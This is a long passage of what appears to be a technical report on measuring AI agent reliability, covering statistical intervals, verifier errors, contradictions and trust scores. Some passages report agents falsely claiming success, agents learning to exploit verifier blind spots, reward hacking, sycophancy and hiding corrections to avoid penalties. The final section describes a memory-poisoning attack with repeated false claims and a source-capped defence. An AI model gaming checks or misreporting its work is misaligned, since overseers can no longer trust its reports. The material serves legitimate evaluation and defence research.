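$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

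For 95% assurance, z is 1.96, which gives the refund agent a Wilson interval of 0.77 to 0.96. This matches the credible interval to two decimal places. Anglin (2026) explains the similarity in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*. The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the pass rate after adding about four imaginary cases, half of them passes, which is much like using a weak prior centred on 0.5.

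The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the θ at which 36 or more passes in 40 would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the θ at which 36 or fewer would have that probability. The lower limit is also the 2.5% quantile of Beta(36, 5), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(37, 4). For the refund agent, the limits are 0.76 and 0.97. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every possible θ, but this guarantee makes it slightly wider than necessary.

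Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and credible intervals came close to 95% at every size. The test favoured the credible interval because the simulation drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Anglin ran a harder test with fixed success rates from 0.5 to 0.95. With high success rates and fewer than 50 cases, the textbook interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never fell below 95%.

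### How width depends on the number of cases

An interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The table shows this for the Wilson interval at a pass rate of 0.90.

| Cases | Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 160 | 144 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 360 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 640 | 576 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.05 |

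The number of cases needed also depends on the success rate. By Anglin's calculations for a close relative of the Wilson interval, an agent with a success rate of 0.90 needs 145 cases for limits within 0.05 of the estimate, and 562 for limits within 0.025. At a success rate of 0.80, the figures are 245 and 983.

These widths can make a very reliable agent seem better understood than it is. With 4 failures in 400 cases, the Wilson interval for θ is only 0.975 to 0.996, but the corresponding interval for the failure rate is 0.4% to 2.5%, and its ends differ by a factor of about six. The refund agent's 4 failures in 40 cases leave its failure rate uncertain by about the same factor. When failures are rare, the relative precision of the failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures.

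The narrowing also assumes that θ stays the same. With a forgetting factor, the total count levels off, so the interval eventually stops narrowing.

### Records without failures

If an agent has never failed, the record can't show that its failure rate is zero, but it can rule out high failure rates. An agent with failure rate p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

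$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 40 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%, and after 300 it is 1%. These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate is higher. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% for that risk, so its upper limit after 40 cases without a failure is 8.8%.

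To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an operator needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. One failure raises that number to about 47,000, and a second to about 63,000. A shop that checks 100 refunds a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000 cases, and would probably change the agent before then, making the older cases count for less. Operators who want stronger conclusions from a shorter clean record have to use prior evidence, which raises the problem of choosing a conservative prior.

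Drug regulators use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect may still exist even if no one had it in a trial of n patients, and that 3/n gives an upper limit on its rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to an agent with no recorded failures, because its verifier may have missed some.

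### Recalculating after every case

A 95% confidence interval is valid for one check, made after a number of cases chosen in advance. A shop with a live dashboard checks the interval after every case, and each check is another chance for the interval to miss θ.

If the refund agent's θ is 0.90, a Wilson interval calculated once, after case 40, misses θ about 6% of the time. If the shop recalculates the interval after every case from the tenth to the fortieth, the chance that at least one of the 31 intervals misses θ is about 17%. If it starts with the first case, the chance is about 25%. If the shop kept recalculating forever, some interval would be certain to miss θ, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed pass rate will eventually differ from θ by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

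These misses do the most harm when people use the interval to decide when to stop. Suppose the shop plans to remove human review once the lower limit rises above 0.85. It will tend to remove it just after a lucky run, when the interval is most likely to be too high. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. It also cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

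Ramdas and colleagues note that planned looks at the data don't invalidate Bayesian inference if the prior expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. A 95% credible interval then contains θ 95% of the time, averaged over the prior, whatever the stopping rule. It can still miss much more often for particular values of θ. A shop that chose a uniform prior for convenience therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

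If the shop fixes the number of looks in advance, it can divide the allowed error among them. With four quarterly reviews, it would use a 98.75% interval each time instead of a 95% one. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.50 and makes the intervals about 27% wider. A dashboard that anyone can check at any time needs a method that works for any number of looks.

### Betting against a hypothesis

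The usual method starts with a bet. Suppose the agent's vendor says that θ is 0.99, and a sceptic who doubts this starts with €1. Before each case, the sceptic chooses a probability q that the agent will pass, and stakes all the money at odds that would be fair if the vendor were right. A pass multiplies the money by q/0.99, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.01. For any claimed value θ₀, the expected multiplier if the claim is true is

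$$\theta_0\cdot\frac{q}{\theta_0}+(1-\theta_0)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-\theta_0}=1$$

The sceptic therefore cannot make money on average if the claim is true, whatever the choice of q, but can make money quickly with a good choice if the claim is false. With q fixed at 0.90, the sceptic loses about 9% of the money on each pass and multiplies it by 10 on each failure, so €1 grows to about €323 after 36 passes and 4 failures.

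By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the sceptic's chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts. For example, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 5%. To see why, suppose the sceptic stops playing on reaching €20. The sceptic's money can't fall below zero, and its expected value stays at €1 because the game is fair. If the chance of reaching €20 were more than 5%, those wins alone would make the expected value more than 0.05 × €20 = €1, which is impossible. The €323 is therefore strong evidence against 0.99, and it would be just as valid if the sceptic had checked the balance after every case.

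The sceptic must choose each q before seeing the outcome, but can base it on earlier cases. One simple choice is the Laplace estimate from the cases so far, q = (S + 1)/(n + 2). Starting with €1, the sceptic's money after S passes and F failures, with n = S + F, is then

$$W_n(\theta_0)=\frac{S!\,F!}{(n+1)!\;\theta_0^{S}(1-\theta_0)^{F}}$$

The order of the outcomes makes no difference. The table shows the results of separate games against six possible values of θ.

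| Value the sceptic bets against | Money after 36 passes and 4 failures | Ruled out at 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | €97 | Yes |
| 0.70 | €12 | No |
| 0.80 | €0.51 | No |
| 0.90 | €0.12 | No |
| 0.95 | €0.27 | No |
| 0.99 | €38 | Yes |

The money in such a game is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, no matter when one stops. A hypothesis can cover a range of values, such as "θ is at least 0.95". Ramdas and colleagues explain that the e-process is then the lowest balance among the games against each value in the range. Here the lowest balance is €0.27, in the game against 0.95, so the record gives no evidence against the hypothesis.

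### Confidence sequences and their price

Playing a game against every possible θ at once gives an interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, keep each value until the game against it reaches 1/α, which is €20 for 95% assurance. Only the game against the true θ could wrongly exclude it, and that game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. The resulting series of intervals is a confidence sequence. The difference from an ordinary confidence interval lies in the position of "for every n":

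$$\text{Ordinary interval: for every } n,\quad P(\theta\in C_n)\ge 0.95$$

$$\text{Confidence sequence:}\quad P(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every } n)\ge 0.95$$

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes this as moving the condition inside the probability statement. The shop can check its results after every case and stop for any reason, and the chance that any of its intervals misses θ is still at most 5%.

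The Laplace bets give wider intervals than the Wilson method. After 40 cases, the refund agent's interval is 0.69 to 0.99, about 1.6 times as wide as the Wilson interval. After 360 passes in 400 cases, it is 0.84 to 0.94, about 1.8 times as wide. Width falls with the square root of the number of cases, so matching the Wilson interval's width would take roughly three times as many cases.

Better bets reduce the extra width of confidence sequences compared with ordinary intervals, but can't eliminate it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that adapting the bets to each candidate value gives narrower intervals than using the same bets against all of them. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences whose widths shrink to zero almost as fast as those of ordinary intervals. The ratio between the two widths grows extremely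 slowly, at the rate given by the law of the iterated logarithm.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *CELEUS* (2026) applies them to model evaluation, where an evaluator can save money by stopping early. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) use them for coding agents whose changes have uncertain benefits, such as a new interface meant to increase user engagement. For each change, they collect evidence that it helped and evidence that it didn't, then calculate bounds on how many of the agent's decisions were right. They tried the method on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku as the two models tried to speed up a Python package. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses e-processes to control which answers a system releases.

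### Outcomes that are not independent

Forty outcomes contain less information if the tasks tend to succeed or fail together than if they are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several reasons why software failures cluster. Similar inputs often arrive one after another, so a program that fails on one will probably fail on the next. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, which makes later failures more likely. A refund agent can have the first problem if many customers return the same faulty product, and the second if it keeps notes from one case to the next.

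Suppose the shop's 40 cases came from 8 days, with 5 cases from each day. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how similar outcomes from the same day are. It is 0 if the day makes no difference and 1 if all the cases on a day pass or fail together. With B cases per batch, the variance of the pass rate is larger than for independent cases by the design effect:

$$1+\rho(B-1)$$

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so the effective sample size is 40/2.2, or about 18. Using 18 instead of 40 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 0.77–0.96 to 0.69–0.97. Anglin recommends a further correction because eight batches give only a rough estimate of how much batches vary. The correction reduces the effective sample size to about 12 and widens the interval to 0.63–0.98.

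However many cases the shop checks from the same eight days, the effective sample size can't exceed 8/0.3, or about 27. Checking cases from new days would help much more. The same applies to repeated runs of one task. GPT-5's four trials per task on τ-bench often ended the same way, so four runs of 40 tasks give an effective sample size far below 160.

Operators have to estimate ρ from the record, and the estimate is very uncertain when the record is short. If the refund agent's four failures fell on four different days, a standard estimate of ρ is zero and the record is worth all 40 cases. If three fell on one day and one on another, the estimate is about 0.35. If all four fell on the same day, the estimate is 0.75 and the record is worth only 10 cases. The pass rate is 0.90 each time, so a shop that stores only the totals can't tell which of these happened.

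Anglin tested the corrections on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.90 and a fairly low correlation of 0.1. With 20 people contributing about 30 texts each, one Wilson-like interval contained the true rate 93.0% of the time when corrected only for the effective sample size, and 94.7% with the further correction. Another option is to resample whole batches instead of individual cases. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) does this for data with repeated measurements from the same participants.

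Confidence sequences don't solve this problem by themselves. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, suggest e-processes for agent runs whose steps depend on one another, though these give wider intervals. But the bets described above are fair only if the chance of a pass is still θ given everything that has already happened. If three refunds have failed this morning because a tool is down, the chance that the fourth will pass is lower than θ. The shop could instead treat each day's pass rate as one observation, since Waudby-Smith and Ramdas' method works for any quantity between 0 and 1. This would be valid if the days were independent, but with only eight observations the interval would be very wide.

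Agents in use also create dependence that batches don't capture. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) notes that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed results back into later prompts. Xie recommends monitoring for sudden changes in behaviour and, after one occurs, suspending old guarantees until they are rebuilt on new data.

### Correcting for verifier errors

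All the intervals so far describe the rate at which the verifier passes the agent's work, not θ itself. Suppose the verifier passes 98% of correct refunds and 40% of wrong ones. An agent with reliability θ then has an expected pass rate of

$$r=0.98\,\theta+0.40\,(1-\theta)$$

An agent that was always wrong would still pass 40% of the time, and a perfect one would pass 98% of the time. Solving for θ gives

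$$\theta=\frac{r-0.40}{0.98-0.40}$$

A pass rate of 0.90 therefore means a true success rate of about 0.86. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction also widens the interval. As θ goes from 0 to 1, the pass rate rises only from 0.40 to 0.98, so converting an interval for the pass rate into one for θ makes it 1/0.58, or about 1.7, times as wide. The refund agent's interval of 0.77–0.96 becomes 0.64–0.97. If its cases also came in the eight correlated batches described above, the interval would be 0.49–0.99.

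Without the correction for verifier errors, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value. After 9,000 passes in 10,000 cases, the uncorrected Wilson interval is 0.894 to 0.906, which excludes the true value of 0.86. A clean record also needs correcting. If a verifier catches only 60% of failures and never rejects correct work, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 5/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 50,000 clean cases.

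The shop also has to estimate the verifier's error rates. Suppose it gave the verifier 20 refunds known to be wrong, and the verifier passed 8 of them. The 95% Wilson interval for that error rate is 0.22 to 0.61. As the error rate rises across this range, the θ implied by a pass rate of 0.90 falls from 0.89 to 0.78. To reduce this uncertainty, the shop would need to test the verifier on more refunds whose correct outcome it already knew, because checking more of the agent's cases with the same verifier wouldn't help.

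The error rates must also apply to the agent under test. A verifier that catches most of one model's mistakes may miss many of another's, and an agent trained to satisfy the verifier may learn to make the mistakes it misses. Cho and colleagues warn that labels from a language model acting as judge can bias the estimate and invalidate its confidence interval, even when the judge is fairly accurate. Statistical methods can correct this bias, but they need a smaller set of true labels to combine with the many automatic ones. For the refund agent, a person could supply these by rechecking a random sample of both passes and failures. With the error rates above, about two of the 36 passes would be wrong.

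## Contradictions: what they add to a pass rate and how to penalise them

An imperfect verifier passes some wrong refund decisions, and counting them usually requires rechecking cases by hand. Contradictions are easier to find and give some indication of how common these errors are. If the agent pays a refund on one run and rejects the same refund on another, one of the two decisions is wrong, even if the verifier passed both.

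### Sources of contradiction

| Conflict between | Example | Side to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to the same case | One run pays the refund, another rejects it | Either |
| Two statements in one conversation | "I have refunded €80" and "no refund has gone out" | Either, unless the agent withdrew one |
| A statement and a tool result or document | The agent promises 60 days for returns, the policy allows 30 | Usually the agent, unless the document is out of date |
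| Two stored memories | Two different delivery addresses for one customer | The older one if the fact can change, otherwise the one from the less reliable source |
| The agent's report and its action log | "Refund paid", with no payment in the log | The report |

A change of mind on new evidence doesn't belong in the table. If the agent says a parcel is lost, checks the courier's site and then says it has arrived, the first statement may have been wrong, but the second rests on better evidence and deserves no penalty. To recognise such cases, a tracking system has to store when the agent made each statement and what it had seen by then.

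Reversals without new evidence are harder to interpret. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, told models that their answers were incorrect and recorded whether the models kept those answers. They scored each model from −1 to +1, where a positive score meant that it kept its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it abandoned its answers more readily the more confident it had been. These models are old, but the spread in their scores suggests that an operator should test what a reversal means for a particular model before penalising reversals.

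### What contradictory pairs prove about the error rate

Suppose an agent answers each question twice, and a share c of the pairs contradict. Let e be the average error rate over all the answers, and let W be the number of wrong answers in a randomly chosen pair. A contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer and any other pair contains at least zero, so the average of W is at least c. That average is also 2e, because each of the two answers is wrong with average probability e. Therefore

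$$2e=\mathbb{E}[W]\ \ge\ c\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\ \ge\ \frac{c}{2}$$

Say the shop runs its refund agent twice on 500 old cases. The verifier passes 970 of the 1,000 decisions, a pass rate of 97%, but in 60 of the 500 cases (12%) one run pays the refund and the other rejects it. Both decisions can't be right, so at least 60 decisions are wrong. The verifier failed only 30 decisions, so it passed at least 30 wrong ones and missed at least half of all the errors. This result is a count of these 1,000 decisions, so it has no sampling error, but extending it to future cases would require error bounds.

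The proof requires that the two answers can't both be right. If the shop's policy leaves some refunds to the agent's discretion, paying and rejecting may both be acceptable, so the pair doesn't prove that either answer is wrong. The pass rate must also be calculated from the same answers as the pairs.

The true error rate can be much higher than c/2. If the agent decided 120 of the 500 cases by a coin flip and got the rest right, about 60 pairs would disagree, as before. But about 120 decisions would be wrong, one in each of those 60 pairs and two in each of another 30 pairs where both runs made the same mistake.

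*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses a similar bound to find errors without an answer key. It gives a model pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The paper calls the rate of these contradictions the consistency floor.

### Errors without contradictions

A low contradiction rate doesn't prove a low error rate, because an agent can give the same wrong answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two rates can differ in current models. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four similar prompts. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times without tools, and the researchers used these answers to calculate the results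 to expect from four runs per prompt.

| Model | Wrong on a single run | Right in some of four runs, wrong in others | Wrong in all four runs | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

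Repeating the prompts exposes many of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's errors, since the model gives both right and wrong answers to almost a third of them. It exposes very few of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, because when that model gets a prompt wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong every time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from prompts that a model never answered correctly, and half from prompts that it answered correctly only some of the time.

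The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families on average. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since one failure in 16 fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, it would get only about 70% of families fully right. It reached 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts. The score also counts refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result by about four points.

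Asking a second model may not help with such prompts either. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and all 18 together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts.

A model that is always wrong on a prompt can still contradict itself by giving different wrong answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match, testing the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each with and without a written chain of reasoning. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on maths problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on hard multiple-choice science questions. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but disagreement between answers became a less reliable sign of the errors that remained.

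*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's most probable answer all give the same wrong answer. In a test from that paper, cited by Althoubi, a detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing.

### Four ways to combine the signals

The 1,000 refund decisions illustrate how a contradiction penalty affects a pass rate. Suppose exactly one decision in each of the 60 contradictory pairs was wrong, there were no other errors, and the verifier caught 30 of these 60 errors. The true success rate is then 0.94.

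| Rule | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|
| Pass rate alone | 0.97 |
| Subtract c, the share of contradictory pairs | 0.85 |
| Subtract c/2 | 0.91 |
| Add one imaginary failure per contradictory pair | 0.92 |
| Cap the rate at 1 − c/2 | 0.94 |

Subtracting c/2 gives a figure that is too low because it counts 30 errors twice, once as failed decisions and again as contradictions. Adding imaginary failures, or pseudo-failures, has the same problem and also makes the record look longer than it is, with 1,060 cases instead of 1,000. To avoid both faults, the shop can check how the verifier marked each contradictory pair. If both decisions passed, it counts one of them as a failure instead. If one had already failed, it changes nothing. Here that gives 940 passes and 60 failures.

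The cap is always a valid upper limit for these decisions, but the true rate is below 0.94 if the agent also made the same mistake twice in some cases. A veto, which sets the score to zero after any contradiction, is useful only as a rule for blocking an action. As an estimate, it would give an agent with one contradiction in 1,000 cases the same score as one that always fails.

These corrections apply to the success rate over many cases. For a single answer, the appropriate tool is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often contradictions appear in right and in wrong answers. Suppose the refund agent's confidence in a case is 0.88, and that checks on past cases found contradictions in 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The odds of being right start at 0.88/0.12 = 7.33. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates:

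$$\text{contradiction: } 7.33\times\frac{0.05}{0.40}=0.92\ \Rightarrow\ 0.48$$

$$\text{no contradiction: } 7.33\times\frac{0.95}{0.60}=11.6\ \Rightarrow\ 0.92$$

The odds of 0.92 in the first line correspond to a confidence of 0.48, and the odds of 11.6 in the second correspond to a confidence of 0.92. About 9% of answers will contain a contradiction, and the average confidence over all answers remains 0.88. If the shop lowered confidence after contradictions but never raised it when there were none, the average would fall to 0.84 and the agent would look less reliable than it is. The check also helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If every case starts at 0.88, the AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.68.

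Atlas multiplies its confidence in a lesson by 0.7 after contrary evidence. A fixed multiplier like this ignores how often contradictions accompany errors. Measuring that rate requires labelled cases, though, and a good agent's record contains few wrong answers. If the 40% rate came from 8 contradictions in 20 wrong answers, its 95% error bounds would put the confidence after a contradiction between about 0.37 and 0.63.

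### Double counting on a single answer

If a sound verifier has failed an answer, the answer is wrong, and a contradiction adds no information. With an imperfect verifier, the effect of a contradiction depends on why the answer failed. The verifier from the previous section passes 98% of right refunds and 40% of wrong ones, so a failure lowers the agent's confidence from 0.88 to 0.20. If contradictions occur independently of the verifier's mistakes, a contradiction lowers it further, to 0.03. But if the verifier failed the case because the agent's message conflicted with the database, the failure already accounts for the contradiction, and confidence should stay at 0.20.

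Contradiction rates should be measured separately for answers that passed and answers that failed, because the two rates can differ greatly. If a verifier rejects every wrong answer that contains a contradiction, then any passed answer that contains one is right, and a penalty would only lower confidence in right answers.

### Composite trust scores

The auditing tool *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's run from 0 to 100 on ten aspects and takes a weighted average. One aspect, tool faithfulness, covers contradictions between the agent's answer and its tools' output, such as reporting a fare of $1,000 when the tool returned $5,000. Its weight is only 0.08, so an agent could otherwise misreport every tool result and still score 92. AgentAudit therefore caps the total at 30 if tool faithfulness, security or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below.

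AgentAudit can count a mistake twice. Its execution integrity score measures drift from the expected run, including consistency in planning, memory, tool selection and tool arguments, which AgentAudit also scores separately. An agent that is perfect except for choosing the wrong tools would get 0 for tool selection, which lowers its total by 10 points, and the same choices would lower its execution integrity. If integrity fell to 30, the total would be 85.8. If it fell to 25, the weighted average would be 85.5, but the cap would reduce the total to 30.

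In the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and GPT-5 averaged 80.6 over nine tasks. These scores can't be used as confidence levels, because Nag and colleagues have not yet calibrated the weights against outcomes. One of the models under test also scored the runs.

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes that telecom networks assign each tool one of several trust states rather than a single number. Conflicting outputs under identical conditions can move a tool to a lower state with fewer permissions, and a restricted tool must go through a monitored period before it regains full trust. This is a sensible way to manage permissions, but the states don't measure how likely a tool is to be right.

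### How many recorded passes survive further checks

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) apply four checks to passes that a benchmark has already recorded. They rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved output, trace where the values in the answer came from, compare the agent's final report with the outcome, and run the agent five times to see whether its score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail). They count a pass as trusted only if it survives all four.

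On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) survived. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a command-line environment, 76 of 180 (42.2%) survived. The five models tested there included newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Repetition removed the most passes on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 changed between pass and fail over five runs. False reports removed only 12, since an agent's claim of success is usually true when it has passed. False reports were much more common when failed runs were included. On Agents' Last Exam, the researchers confirmed them in 17 of 97 tasks for Claude Opus 5 and 55 of 97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

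The 22.6% does not estimate how many passes were correct, because many correct passes will fail the repetition check. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting the same result in all five runs. The check is also noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of runs, and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another.

Sediqin and colleagues note that the report check relies on the repeated grading, so the two checks are not independent evidence. Their all-or-nothing rule prevents double counting, because a pass that fails two checks is rejected only once. But false alarms still accumulate, so four independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of good passes would together reject about 19% of them.

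### Whether removing contradictions improves accuracy

Forecasting is a useful test because contradictions between probabilities are easy to measure and the true outcomes become known later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini logically related questions. One of their measures of inconsistency was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader who bets against both is sure to profit.

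Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, but the link depended on the check. Inconsistency in conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the simplest check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The link may exist only because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions made them more consistent on the targeted checks but did not reliably make them more accurate.

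Simple geometry explains why the gain can be small. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q. The smallest adjustment that makes them add up to 1 moves both by the same amount, and it always lowers the sum of their squared errors by

$$\frac{(p+q-1)^2}{2}$$

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the adjusted values are 0.75 and 0.25. If the event happens, the summed error falls from 0.17 to 0.125, but the error on the event itself rises from 0.01 to 0.0625. Only the sum is guaranteed to improve, so a user who asked about the event may get a worse forecast. The adjustment treats both numbers as equally doubtful, even though one may rest on much better evidence.

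In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Adjusting the numbers alone removed every contradiction and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but worsened the score by 4.0%. The best method, a small model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, improved the score by 9.3% and cut contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. The most accurate forecasts were therefore not the most consistent, and most of the benefit came from working out which forecast had better support.

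An earlier evaluation, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), found that most models reliably understood mutually exclusive and nested questions. Yuan and colleagues may have found otherwise because they asked the forecaster each related question separately, so it couldn't see its own conflicting answers.

### Side effects of penalties

A penalty that only changes an operator's estimate does not change the agent's behaviour. If developers use the same penalty in training, or tell the agent that contradictions count against it, the agent may learn to avoid contradictions in unhelpful ways. It can keep repeating its first answer after the evidence has changed, or give vague answers that rarely contradict anything, such as telling every customer that "your refund is being processed". Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question.

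*Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models for consistency across related outputs, for instance by adding a penalty to the usual training objective. Such training has had mixed results in experiments. In *CLARity* (2025), a consistency reward based on fixed text patterns cut answer accuracy by 11.4% and made responses shorter, because the model learned to match the patterns. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded similar answers to rephrased questions and had better results. Accuracy rose on one question set and fell only from 61% to 59% on another.

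Whether the training helps may depend on which behaviour was stable beforehand. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven consistency methods. Some methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. A model that always agrees with the user is consistent in that respect, so rewarding consistency can strengthen the habit.

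An operator can expose vagueness and stubbornness by counting contradictions per specific, checkable claim and reporting how many such claims the agent makes. Corrections that cite new evidence should carry no penalty, because otherwise an agent that discovers its own mistake scores better by hiding it.

### False corroboration in memory

Agents that store memories face the opposite problem, in which many statements agree because they share a source. If an attacker plants the same false claim fifty times, an agent that counts each copy as independent evidence will eventually favour the claim over the truth. This is the same mistake as treating correlated test cases as independent.

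*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. Nous updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving each new statement a reliability r. At first, Singh estimated r from wording, so "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. This worked well when confident statements were usually true, but it was easy to exploit. A false claim phrased as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" received a reliability of 0.96.

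Singh's remedy is to cap trust by source:

$$r=\min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{trust suggested by the wording})$$

Confident wording can then lower the benefit of the doubt a source receives, but never raise it. In a simulation, an attacker added false statements through a channel with a trust level of 0.2 after four trusted statements had established a fact. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

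| Memory rule | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the latest statement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Believe the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust by wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The update formula explains the zeros in the last row. With two possible values, each statement multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2 this factor is 0.25, so every false statement makes the false value less likely, as if the source usually lied. At 0.5 the factor is 1 and repetition has no effect. Above 0.5, each repetition makes the asserted value more likely. If the four trusted statements each had a reliability of 0.9, fifty false ones at 0.55 would outweigh them. Singh likewise found that the defence worked up to a channel trust of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. A memory that counted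 all copies from one source as a single statement would not depend on this threshold, provided it could recognise the copies.

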